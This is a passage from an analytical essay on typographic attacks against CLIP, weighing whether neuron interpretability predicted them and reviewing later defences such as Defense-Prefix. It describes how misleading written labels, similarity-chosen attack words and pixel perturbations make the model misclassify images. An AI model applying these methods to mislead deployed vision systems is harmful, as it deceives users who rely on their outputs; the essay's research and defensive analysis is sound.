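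Other researchers have since tried to derive attacks from neurons systematically. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt describe neurons in a vision-transformer version of CLIP by matching each neuron's effect to a few entries from a pool of descriptions such as "dog", "blue" and "yellow". They report that their tools can generate adversarial examples automatically. If a program can go from a description of a neuron to an image that fools the model, the inference no longer depends on a researcher noticing a promising word. But their claim is about adversarial examples in general, and their success cannot show what led OpenAI's team to the apple in 2021.

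Not all researchers who study how typographic attacks work describe the 2021 result as a prediction. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites Goh and colleagues for the attack itself, which it attributes to CLIP paying too much attention to text in images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also cites earlier work only for the vulnerability, which it says arises because CLIP's image encoder fails to separate what an object looks like from what the writing on it means.

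## The view that knowing CLIP could read was enough

OpenAI announced CLIP's ability to read two months before it published anything about multimodal neurons. On the second view, knowing about this ability was enough to predict typographic attacks, because a model that can read and has to give one answer per picture will sometimes answer with what is written in the picture. The neurons may still explain how this happens.

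### How well CLIP could read

In its January 2021 announcement, OpenAI listed optical character recognition, the reading of text in images, among the tasks CLIP could do without further training. It called this an "exciting behavior" that standard ImageNet models do not show. The scores are in an appendix to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which was public by late February. Radford and colleagues write there that they noticed the ability early in CLIP's development and then measured it on five datasets:

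| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise a handwritten digit | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Read a house number in a street photograph | 51.0% | not reported |
| IIIT5K | Recognise a single word cropped from a photograph | 90.0% | not reported |
| Hateful Memes | Tell hateful memes from harmless ones | 63.3 | 77.3 |
| SST-2 | Tell whether a sentence from a film review, shown as an image, is positive or negative | 67.9% | 80.5% |

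(The Hateful Memes figures give the chance, in percent, that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50.)

CLIP read single words well but numbers badly. On handwritten digits, it scored lower zero-shot than logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The announcement therefore described CLIP's zero-shot reading as "mixed".

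The last two datasets are more relevant to the attacks. A linear classifier using CLIP's image vectors judged the film reviews about as well as a simple language model given the text, so the vectors carried some of the sentences' meaning as well as their letters. Hateful Memes is the closest of the five tests to a labelled object, because memes usually put words over a photograph. But the words in a meme are part of what the classifier is supposed to judge, whereas the label on an apple is meant to mislead it.

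### From reading to a wrong answer

CLIP has no separate procedure for reading. The test with single words was ordinary zero-shot classification, with pictures of words in place of pictures of objects. A score of 90% therefore means that a picture of the word "pizza" usually gets a vector close to that of the text "pizza". Anyone who knew this could expect CLIP to answer "pizza" when shown only the word and asked to choose from a list of foods.

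When a picture contains a chihuahua and a word, CLIP still produces one vector and gives one answer, and both the dog and the word can affect that answer.

This argument also implies that written labels should not fool a network that can't read. Goh and colleagues similarly wrote that the attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. The ability to read is easier to test for, because a researcher can show the model words without deciding which of its neurons count as multimodal.

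Researchers could also find attack texts that don't name their targets without examining neurons. A program could render every word in a dictionary, along with strings such as three dollar signs, as separate images and record which class CLIP chose for each. If CLIP classified the image of "trash" as a waste container, the word would be worth trying on photographs. Goh and colleagues ran a similar brute-force search but limited it to class names.

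In March, OpenAI used both explanations. After attributing the piggy-bank error to the finance neuron, it explained the success of handwritten labels by CLIP's "ability to read text robustly", without mentioning a neuron. (Two months earlier, it had been less impressed with that ability.)

### Who proposed the attacks

The best evidence of how the idea arose is the list of contributions at the end of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which gives a partial order of events but no dates. Goh and colleagues write that Alec Radford "first observed that CLIP was learning to read" and proposed typographic attacks "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Chelsea Voss then confirmed the attacks. She also proposed looking for ones "in the wild" and found some. She studied how neurons respond to images of dictionary words only after finishing this part of the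 project.

Two details support the view that knowing CLIP could read was enough to suggest the attacks. The person who proposed them was the first to notice that CLIP could read, while Gabriel Goh discovered the multimodal neurons. Voss's survey of how neurons respond to words came after the attacks, so it can't have suggested them. But the team must have known something about text-sensitive neurons by then, since they used such neurons to find "trash" and the dollar signs.

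The list does not settle the matter, because Goh and colleagues don't say who discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, or how. This discovery goes further than noticing that CLIP can read. It could have come from CLIP's outputs, for example if someone saw CLIP classify photographs of shops or packaging by the writing on them. It could also have come from neurons, if someone found that a neuron with a large weight for a class also responded to that class's name. Radford advised Goh every week, and Goh was a co-author of the paper that introduced CLIP, so either could easily have learned what the other had observed.

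If the team made the discovery from CLIP's outputs, they had already seen text influence its answers and set out to produce the effect deliberately. The neurons would then have contributed little to the original idea, even if they later supplied some of the words. If the team made the discovery from the neurons, Radford's proposal was close to the inference that the first view describes.

### What people outside OpenAI noticed

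People outside OpenAI were trying to fool CLIP within about a week of its release. On 12 January 2021, Stanislav Fort reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that the classic attack of making tiny changes to an image's pixels could make CLIP choose almost any class he wanted. He used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and typically needed fewer than 100 rounds of changes to raise CLIP's score for a wrong class above 90%.

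Fort then reworded the list of classes. CLIP classified an airplane picture he had altered to pass as a "frog" as a "toad" when that word was on the list instead. It matched another airplane, altered to pass as a "deer", to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". He took this as support for the idea that the altered image really does resemble the wrong class to CLIP. Fort was looking for ways to fool CLIP and had seen that its errors carried over to words with similar meanings, but his post does not mention writing a word on the picture.

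Other people used CLIP to produce images. *Alien Dreams*, an essay on the art scene that grew out of this, compares CLIP to a "natural language steering wheel" for image generators. A generator makes an image, CLIP scores how well the image matches a prompt, and the program repeatedly adjusts the generator's input to raise the score. One early version was Big Sleep, a technique by the Twitter user advadnoun. The developer lucidrains created a code repository for it on 18 January 2021.

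A program like this will use anything that raises the score, including writing. On her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane described giving one such program the prompt "Tyrannosaurus Rex". The result was abstract and smeary, and the program "even resorts to trying to write 'tyrannosaurus' everywhere". A reader could have inferred that CLIP scores a written word much as it scores the thing itself. But the post advertises a paperback with a publication date of 23 March 2021, which doesn't establish that the post came before OpenAI's article. The program also had no photograph of another object, so its result didn't show that a word could override one.

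Members of the public could experiment with CLIP too. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, helped build paint.wtf, a game in which people drew prompts such as "a shark in a barrel" and CLIP ranked the results. The game was running by 4 February, when Kate Hayden wrote about it in *Notebook* (2021). A player who wrote out the prompt instead of drawing it would have been testing whether CLIP accepts a word in place of a picture. If players found before March that this worked, they had noticed part of the effect without examining any neurons, but this alone would not have shown whether the word still wins when the picture clearly shows something else.

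### "In retrospect predictable"

On 5 March, the day after the article on neurons came out, Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, called the effect of handwritten labels "really cool and in retrospect predictable (alas!)". His comment is good evidence for the view that reading was enough, because he knew how CLIP classified images and had written his own code to attack it. But his earlier work is evidence against that view, since he had worked on fooling the same model in January and the post he wrote then was about pixels. He may have thought of written labels without mentioning them, though "alas" suggests that he hadn't.

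People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easily they could have foreseen it. One way to correct for this is to imagine the opposite result. If OpenAI had reported that CLIP ignored the label and still recognised the apple, that would also have been easy to explain from what was known in February. CLIP was poor at handwritten digits, a label covers only a small part of the picture, and the class descriptions usually begin with "a photo of", which ought to favour the object. If what was known can explain either result, it did not predict the one that occurred.

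No forecast of the attack published before 4 March is known, but this is weak evidence that nobody made one, because CLIP had been public for only two months and people often don't write down what they expect. More importantly, the ability to read text in an image does not imply that the text will override the rest of the image, just as a person can read "iPod" on an apple and still recognize the apple.

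A simplified model makes the gap clearer. Suppose the image vector is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the word:

$$v = a\,u_{\text{object}} + b\,u_{\text{word}}$$

Here $u_{\text{object}}$ and $u_{\text{word}}$ are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and each points the same way as the description of its class. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two parts. The cosine similarities are then

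$$s_{\text{object}} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad s_{\text{word}} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

In a reading test the picture contains only a word, so $a$ is zero and $s_{\text{word}}$ is 1 however small $b$ is. CLIP can therefore pass with only a weak response to the word. On a labelled apple, CLIP chooses the word only if $b$ is larger than $a$, so its scores on isolated words show that $b$ is above zero but not how it compares with $a$. To estimate that from the training method alone, a forecaster would have needed to know how often captions repeat the writing in a picture and how often they describe the rest, but OpenAI had not released the training data.

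Later measurements confirm that a word can be easy to read and still have little effect. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, by Wang, Zhao and Larson, used 579 one-word class names as attack texts, all in the same style. Some words made CLIP misclassify fewer than 5% of the photographs as the class they name. Wang and colleagues classed a word as highly effective if it succeeded on more than 20%. Some failures may be due to rare words that CLIP doesn't know. Even so, nobody could have predicted which words would work, or how often, just from knowing that CLIP can read.

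### Choosing words without looking at neurons

CLIP's outputs can still provide much of this information. Wang and colleagues expected an attack to work best when the word names something that CLIP already rates as similar to the picture, because the word then has to move the image vector only a short distance. They tested this on OpenCLIP with five sets of 579 photographs, each set containing one photograph from each of 579 classes. In each set, they paired each of their 579 words with a different photograph and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

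They compared three main ways of making the pairs:

- At random.
- By the strength of the word. They had already tried every word on all the photographs in their larger collection, so they knew which ones worked most often. They gave the strongest words to the photographs that OpenCLIP classified most confidently, which are the hardest to attack.
- By similarity. They computed the cosine similarity between the photograph, before adding any text to it, and each word, and chose the most similar word that was still available and did not name the correct class.

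Pairing by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing. It also led to more of the wrong answers being the class named by the word. Pairing by strength did about as well as random pairing.

Because the words are class names, the similarity method comes close to writing CLIP's second choice on the picture. The argument from neurons predicts that the target class will gain on the correct one, but not whether it will gain enough to overtake it. CLIP's similarities for the original photograph provide part of the answer because they show how far ahead the correct class is, and anyone who can run the model can compute them.

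The poor result for strong words is less informative than it looks, because each word had to be used exactly once per set. The weak words were therefore always used too, and knowing the strong ones could help only a little. When Wang and colleagues allowed words to repeat up to ten times, pairing by strength improved faster than pairing by similarity but still did worse. They did not try choosing words from neurons, so the experiment does not compare the two approaches directly.

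Choosing words by their CLIP similarity also made the attack more effective against InstructBLIP, a vision-language model with a similar image encoder. Wang and colleagues wrote a word in a white strip above each photograph and asked the model to choose between the correct class and the class named by the word. Random words reduced its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words chosen by similarity reduced it from 63% to 39%.

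Wang and colleagues showed that useful attack texts need not be obvious. For a photograph of a pizza, their method chose "sidewinder", a kind of snake, and the model gave the photograph that label. A person working from the meaning of the words would have had no reason to try "sidewinder", and the method found it without examining any neurons. But Wang and colleagues already knew that written labels can fool CLIP, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the attack from CLIP's outputs in 2021.

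## The view that the classifier made no real mistake

The third view is that CLIP was not fooled, or at least that the experiments don't show that it was. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that dollar signs can "fool our model" into classifying a dog as a piggy bank. The first two views accept this description and disagree only about what would have led someone to expect the result.

### One answer for a picture of two things

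Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, raised this objection in his weekly *Alignment Newsletter* soon after the article appeared. He found the attack interesting but disliked the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" because he thought it suggested that CLIP was dumb and had made an elementary mistake.

CLIP classifies the labelled apple by completing a caption such as "an image of ___" with a single class name, and no class name covers both the apple and the paper. CLIP might therefore "know" that the image shows an apple with a note on it and still choose "iPod". Shah warned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod, which he considered too strong a claim for the evidence at the time.

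The claim that CLIP "knows" a labelled apple isn't an iPod can be given a testable meaning. If CLIP's image vector for the apple differs consistently from its vectors for iPods, some set of captions or some other classifier should be able to tell them apart. The top answer from one list of class names doesn't test this.

CLIP's training also makes the choice look more reasonable, because CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. On the internet, a picture containing the word "iPod" probably shows an advertisement or a box more often than a piece of fruit, so "iPod" may be a good guess at the caption. It is still the wrong answer for someone who wants to sort photographs of fruit. Shah's objection is consistent with that, since it concerns what the wrong answer shows about CLIP.

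### Offering a caption that covers both

Gwern Branwen, who publishes essays and a newsletter on Gwern.net, went further in a reply to Shah. He wrote that the problem had already been solved, and that these were attacks only on the most generous interpretation, because CLIP can tell the difference. He thought its ability to connect a written word with its meaning was to its credit. In his newsletter *March 2021 News* (2021), he put the word "attacks" in quotation marks.

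Branwen also noted that a bare class name can be a poor prompt. The ImageNet class "crane" could be a bird or a machine, and context such as "A photograph of a" can help. The names "iPod" and "Granny Smith" are not ambiguous in this way, but it is unclear whether the caption is supposed to describe the object or the writing.

As evidence, he linked to a Twitter thread by Noa Nabeshima, "Avoiding textual adversarial examples", and to a YouTube video. Shah reported on both in his next issue. He wrote that better-worded captions significantly reduced the errors, and he now accepted that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. His summary is evidence that rewording can work, but it doesn't show how often, because it omits the error rates and the number of images and captions.

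The invented example of the dog and the dollar signs shows why rewording might help. Suppose the user adds a third description, "a dog with dollar signs drawn on it", with a weight of 0.08 for the dog neuron, 0.1 for the finance neuron and the same 0.275 for everything else. The similarities are then:

| Description | Plain photograph | With dollar signs |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.280 | 0.224 |
| "piggy bank" | 0.220 | 0.248 |
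| "a dog with dollar signs drawn on it" | 0.268 | 0.274 |

"Dog" still wins for the plain photograph. When the dollar signs are added, the new description wins with about 93%, instead of "piggy bank". Only the list of descriptions has changed, and the neurons and their activations are the same.

However, the new description scores higher because it mentions both things CLIP responds to. "A piggy bank with a dog painted on it" also mentions both, so it could receive the same weights and score equally high. To show that CLIP distinguishes the object from the decoration, a test would have to offer both descriptions and check that the correct one scores higher. Shah's summary doesn't mention such a control. The colour experiments by Arias and colleagues give some reason to doubt that CLIP would pass, since its answers hardly changed when the description referred to the background instead of the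 letters.

The user also has to anticipate the note to write a caption like "an apple with a note saying iPod". Pairing each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the names of the other 999 would require 999,000 extra captions, and the list would still not include "trash" or three dollar signs. A general phrase like "with a label on it" avoids that list, but it adds the same words to every class, so it may not favour the apple over the iPod.

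### Correct labels on 10,000 pictures

Fort measured how much a written word can help CLIP. He wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand on paper, saved each as an image, and pasted the correct name onto each of the 10,000 test pictures. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

This shows that the writing strongly affects CLIP's answer. CLIP had preferred a wrong class in each of those 1,263 pictures, and adding the sticker changed its answer to the correct one. But a program that only read the stickers would also have scored 100%, because each sticker named the object it was on. The experiment therefore can't show whether following the writing is an error.

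Fort says that wrong labels typically change the classifier's answer, but he gives examples rather than a rate. In one exception, a "truck" sticker on a cat left some of the probability on "cat".

Fort then tested whether tiny changes to the pixels could override a sticker. He took a correctly classified picture, pasted on the name of a second class, and adjusted the pixels to make CLIP choose a third. This worked easily, and the changes were very hard to see. His January attack had needed no writing in the picture, so the weakness is not specific to text. Stickers naming the correct class did not protect against pixel changes.

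The pixel attack, by contrast, causes an error on any interpretation. CLIP classifies a bird with a "deer" sticker and altered pixels as an automobile, although the picture contains neither an automobile nor the word "automobile". No change to the captions would make that answer reasonable. Fort concluded that a sticker "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack", which is close to Shah's position.

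After talking to Shah and Yihui Quek, Fort also tried limiting where the pixels could change. In one example, changes anywhere in the picture raised the probability of "automobile" to 98%, and changes only outside the sticker raised it to 96%. Changes of the same size inside the sticker often failed to change the answer, possibly because the sticker is small. In one of these failed attempts, the probability of "bird", the object in the picture, went up. Fort interprets this as a sign that he had damaged CLIP's ability to read the sticker and so reduced the sticker's influence on the answer. If he is right, the image vector contained information about the bird all along, and the sticker outweighed it, much as Shah suspected.

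### Answers that fit neither the object nor the writing

The apple is the easiest case for this view, because the picture contains the word "iPod". The piggy bank is harder, because the photograph shows a dog and contains neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank". The list of classes includes many breeds of dog, so a person who had to pick one class name would pick a breed of dog.

Changing the captions also wouldn't affect the success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, because they come from a linear probe, which uses no captions. The probe learned the waste container class from photographs, yet adding the word "trash" to an image nearly always changed its prediction to that class. Someone who holds this view can still reply that the probe never learned to discount misleading labels because it wasn't trained on any. A probe trained on labelled objects might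 do better with the same image vectors. So these results show that unclear captions can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show that CLIP's image vectors have lost the information needed to identify the object.

The idea that CLIP puts reading before looking comes from an early follow-up, *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021), which described its behaviour as "read first, look later". Noever and Noever made pictures with conflicting words and images, had CLIP classify them among the ImageNet classes, and compared its answers with those of ResNeXt, a network trained only to classify images. They discuss individual examples but don't report an overall success rate, so Wang and colleagues' later tests with 579 words are much better evidence of how often labels work.

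Some of the examples resemble the piggy bank. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a "bee". It classified a medical symbol with two snakes as a stethoscope, then as a "medicine chest" after "poison" was written on it. "Bee" and "medicine chest" are related to the written words but don't match them, so they are hard to defend as accurate descriptions of part of the picture.

In others, the picture won:

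- The word "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T car made CLIP less certain but did not change its top answer. "Mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did.
- "Meat loaf" changed the answer for an empty crossword puzzle. When other words filled the background, it worked only in a large enough font.
- On a picture from a series about meat loaf and French loaf, black letters changed the answer and red ones did not.

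"Read first, look later" is therefore misleading if taken literally, because details such as the size of the letters affect whether the writing or the object determines the answer. This is also a problem for the charitable interpretation that CLIP had in effect taken the task to be naming whatever the writing names. In that case, small letters should have worked as well as large ones, provided that CLIP could read them. It had apparently registered the small "bike", since the word affected its scores. The object and the word seem instead to both add to the scores, and the larger contribution determines the answer.

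### Learning a better question

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested more systematically what changing the question can do. They added one artificial word to the class descriptions, so that "a photo of a dog" became "a photo of a [DP] dog", and left both of CLIP's networks unchanged. A photograph therefore has the same image vector with and without the prefix, so any improvement must come from the change to the text.

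The artificial word has no spelling or dictionary meaning. CLIP's text side begins by turning each word into a list of numbers, and Azuma and Matsui used training to find a suitable list for the new one:

1. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and made a second copy of each with a wrong class name drawn on it.
2. For the copies with writing, they adjusted the word's numbers to make CLIP more likely to choose the object's class.
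3. For the original photographs, they penalised any difference between CLIP's probabilities with the prefix and its usual ones, and gave this penalty three times the weight of the other goal.

The penalty keeps "[DP] dog" close in meaning to "dog". Without it, average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 55.43%.

They tested the prefix on ten standard image collections, with and without added writing, and on three collections of photographs of real objects with misleading tags. The two existing collections of this kind had only 171 and 110 images, so they made a larger one, RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs in 100 categories. CLIP chose from a list that included the names of both the objects and the tags. The figures are for correct answers, so any wrong answer counts against CLIP, whether or not it matches the tag:

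| Test images | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, ten collections | 61.55% | 60.91% |
| The same collections with wrong names drawn on | 34.59% | 44.20% |
| Objects with tags, average of three collections | 46.82% | 64.52% |
| RTA-100 alone | 47.20% | 58.00% |

On RTA-100, CLIP got 108 more photographs right with the prefix than without it. For at least that many, the image vector contained enough information to identify the object, but the usual description did not use it. This is good evidence for Shah's view, and it comes from many more pictures than the example of the labelled apple.

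Even with the prefix, CLIP gets 420 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. On the ten standard collections, the drawn-on names lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and the prefix recovered a little over a third of that loss. The remaining errors show that adding context to a class name had not "already solved" the problem. The descriptions without the prefix already began with "a photo of a", and CLIP was still wrong on more than half of RTA-100. A different prefix might have recovered more, so these errors don't prove that CLIP's image vectors lack the necessary information.

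Calling the prefix a question is also a stretch, because no user could have written it. Azuma and Matsui found it by training on pictures with misleading writing. The description supplies the classifier's weights, so changing the description changes the classifier. The prefix shows that a better classifier exists for the same image vectors, but not that CLIP understood the picture and only misunderstood the request.

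Asking about one object at a time doesn't remove the problem either. Azuma and Matsui also tested RegionCLIP, a system derived from CLIP that labels separate regions of a picture. They supplied the correct regions and drew a misleading word inside each. Its score on COCO, a standard collection for object detection, fell from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. Although RegionCLIP could give a picture many labels, each region still contained both an object and a word and got only one.

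Defense-Prefix is now one of the older defences, and even in 2023 it wasn't the best on every test. PAINT, an earlier method that retrains the image side and blends the result with the original network, reached 49.93% on the collections with drawn-on names, but only 55.00% on real objects with tags. More recent methods also act on the image side, including the 2026 work on suppressing CLIP's typographic circuits. With models that answer in free text, a user can instead ask the model to name the object and ignore the writing, though this has had mixed success.

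### A prediction about the captions as well

The prediction "CLIP will classify this apple as an iPod" leaves out the list of descriptions used in the experiment. If the list also described an apple with a note, CLIP could give a different answer to the same picture.

The argument from neurons has the same gap. The changes in activation depend only on the picture and CLIP's image encoder, but the weights come from the descriptions, and part of the correct class's original lead does too. Someone who knew exactly how dollar signs affect every neuron would still need the wording of the descriptions to work out whether "piggy bank" overtakes "dog", and the rest of the list of classes to work out whether "piggy bank" comes first.

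If this view is right, the 2021 result is as much a prediction about how CLIP is queried as about the model itself. Studying the neurons could support the claim that dollar signs activate a neuron associated with piggy banks, whatever captions the user later chooses. But the claim that CLIP will answer "piggy bank" also depends on the user asking for a single class name and offering no caption that fits the whole picture. With a linear probe, training photographs replace the captions, so a prediction would have to specify those photographs instead.

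## What counts as an advance prediction and how the 2021 result measures up

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it, which means being built to fit a result its author already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes later called their special value "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the theory more credible.

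*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) defends the value of prediction with an example about coin flips. One person watches 99 flips, writes down the results and adds a guess for the 100th. Another predicts all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Even if their lists are identical, the second person's guess about the 100th flip seems far more credible. The odds of getting 99 flips right by luck are about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method.

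Maher's example shows why it matters whether researchers predicted the attacks from the neurons. It is clear that a label can fool CLIP, but less clear that inspecting neurons is a reliable way to find out what a model will do. Olah hoped the result would support the second claim. A successful advance prediction would be much stronger evidence for it than an explanation found afterwards.

### Four standards

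The simplest standard for an advance prediction is that the claim came before the observation. Karl Popper held a version of this, and critics object that it makes the support for a theory depend on when somebody happened to learn a fact. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* avoids part of the problem by defining prediction by what the predictor knows, so a claim about a past event can be a prediction if the person making it doesn't know whether the event happened.

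John Worrall and others proposed use-novelty instead, which requires only that the theorist did not use the observation to build the theory. Einstein knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit but did not use it to construct general relativity, so it could still count in the theory's favour. Critics reply that a theory's support shouldn't depend on what its author was thinking. In his later work, Worrall therefore considers whether the theorist needed the observation rather than whether they used it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the observation came first.

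Popper also required a prediction to be risky, meaning that someone who didn't know the theory would have expected a different result. Deborah Mayo similarly calls a test severe if a claim would be unlikely to pass it if the claim were false. She discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards did not test them severely.

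Under Alan Musgrave's standard, a result is a novel prediction of a theory only if the best available rival does not also predict it. The main rival to the neuron-based account of typographic attacks is the simpler explanation that CLIP can read and must give a single answer.

### Some written label will change the answer

The weakest claim is that some label will change CLIP's answer for some object. It is unclear whether the team predicted this in advance, because they may have seen CLIP answer with the writing in a picture before Radford proposed the attacks.

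The claim does better on use-novelty. None of the team's methods for describing neurons required a mislabelled apple.

The claim was only moderately risky. Someone familiar with GoogLeNet would have been surprised that a paper tag could change how a model classified an apple. But a single success was enough to confirm the claim, and the team could try as many objects and labels as they liked. Even if words had only a weak influence on CLIP, the team would probably have eventually found a photograph where the correct class led so narrowly that a label could change the result. The rival account predicts the same outcome, so the result can't show that the neurons were needed.

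### Three dollar signs will produce "piggy bank"

A claim about a particular text is more demanding. The team chose the three dollar signs after looking at neurons, and nothing suggests that they had already seen the signs change an answer. They could describe the finance neuron without using photographs of dogs or chainsaws covered in dollar signs, so the claim also satisfies use-novelty.

How severe the test was depends on the claim being tested. The claim that dollar signs work as an attack on CLIP passed a severe test. If they had no effect, the success rate would have been close to zero, but it was 36.4%, which is far too high to be chance.

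The three published successes don't establish that neurons show which texts will work, because the number of failures is unknown. Suppose that one in ten plausible texts works as an attack (an invented figure) and that looking at neurons doesn't improve those odds. If the team had tried only three texts, the chance of all three working would have been 0.1%. If they had tried thirty, the chance of at least three working would have been about 59%. Three successes could therefore be strong evidence for the method or almost none, depending on how many texts the team tried.

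The rival account does not distinguish dollar signs from other text about money, so the explanation based on neurons has some advantage here, though its size is unknown.

### Models without multimodal neurons are immune

Goh and colleagues reported no trials of typographic attacks on other models, so the claim that these models are immune is the clearest example of an advance prediction. It was also risky, since a single vulnerable network without multimodal neurons could refute it.

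A defender could still rescue the claim by appealing to undiscovered multimodal neurons. Popper called such a rescue ad hoc when nobody can test it independently. Examining the neurons before trying any labels would test this one independently, but Goh and colleagues didn't specify how thorough the search must be.

The rival account also predicts that most older classifiers are immune, because they can't recognize written words. The two accounts disagree only about a network that recognizes words well but spreads each word over many neurons, none of which looks multimodal on its own. The attack should work on such a network if recognizing words is enough, but not if multimodal neurons are necessary. Later tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers can do little to decide between the accounts, because a classifier unaffected by written labels would fit both.

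The results for the three claims are:

| Standard | Some label will change an answer | Dollar signs will produce "piggy bank" | Other models are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came before the observation | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Did not need the observation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could easily have failed | Only partly | Yes for this text, unknown for the method | Yes, if someone checks the neurons first |
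| Rival did not predict the same | No | Partly | Only for unusual networks |

### What would have made it a stronger prediction

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contains no dated prediction, expected success rate or control set of words. If the team had published a dated list of the texts they planned to try, readers could have told whether the prediction came before the tests and how many of the texts failed.

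If the team had stated an expected rate, a result like 36.4% could have counted against the account. The team had most of what it needed to estimate one. It could have measured how much dollar signs raised the finance neuron's activation on a few photographs, multiplied the increase by the neuron's weight in the classifier, and counted the other photographs in which the correct label led the attack's target label by less than that amount. The estimate would have been rough, because other neurons also respond to the writing. But if it had come close to the actual rate, it would have shown that the finance neuron accounted for much of the effect.

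As a control, the researchers could have asked people who had never seen the neurons to suggest words for the same classes, then tested both sets of words, along with unrelated ones, on the same photographs. If the words chosen from the neurons had caused CLIP to misclassify more photographs, the neurons would have provided information that the words' meanings did not.

*State of the field* quotes the view that lying about whether one had predicted a result is "akin to fabricating experimental results". Goh and colleagues did not claim to have made an advance prediction and wrote only of a hypothesis. The stronger idea, that the neurons predicted the attacks, comes mostly from how readers interpret the order of the text.

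### Baseballs and sharks

Three of the people who worked on the 2021 article had helped to work out a network's errors from its internal activations two years earlier. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each. A program placed similar sets of activations near each other on a map and divided the map into cells. The team then used feature visualisation to produce a picture for each cell and estimated which classes the cell supported.

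They used this to look for differences between "grey whale" and "great white shark". One picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They concluded that the network used the same detector for baseball stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

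This example does very well on Musgrave's standard. Someone who knew only that the network had to choose one label for two objects would have expected "grey whale" or "baseball". The map gave a reason to expect a shark, which wasn't in the picture. Nothing in the 2021 article is as surprising, since dollar signs and piggy banks are both associated with money.

Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the target class in about two in five photographs, or about half when the team could choose the best corner and size. They also tried a patch of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering the original object. But noise is a weak control, because it doesn't show how often a picture of another ordinary object would have worked.

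They acknowledge that some comparisons between classes revealed no such patches, that some pictures on the map had no effect when they tried them, and that they tested only one model.

### Blue water and igloos

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas instead of descriptions written by people. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they marked the parts of images where its activation was in the top 0.5%. A program then searched for a combination of labelled concepts that covered the same parts. For one neuron, it found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

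That neuron contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas therefore expected that making the water in a picture blue would lower the score for this class, and the network's answer did change to "grotto". The same change fooled several other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests a bias in the training data. Another neuron responded to ice and igloos and contributed to the class "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but it didn't fool all the other networks.

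The igloo attack is surprising, and the formula came before it. But Mu and Andreas demonstrate these attacks with individual pictures and an appendix on the size and position of the pasted pieces. They don't report a success rate over many photographs or a comparison with objects chosen another way. The examples therefore show that a formula can lead to an error, but not how often it does.

The formulas are also only rough descriptions. Mu and Andreas scored each one by dividing the area that both the formula and the neuron picked out by the area that either picked out. A perfect match would score 1, but even formulas with up to ten concepts averaged 0.099. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. An object pasted into a photograph may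 well produce a weaker activation that the formula does not cover.

### From neuron descriptions to misleading pictures

Gandelsman and colleagues came closest to a controlled test, using ViT-B-32, a vision-transformer version of CLIP. They first estimated each neuron's effect on the image vector through the attention heads in later layers. A neuron's effect points in roughly the same direction for every image. Because CLIP's image and text vectors share a space, a program could approximate that direction as a weighted sum of text vectors for words it chose from the 30,000 most common in English. The words for one neuron included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

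A neuron that combines boats and cars might make CLIP confuse the two. To find useful words for a pair of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues calculated the direction from the correct class to the target class:

$$v = t_{\text{target}} - t_{\text{correct}}$$

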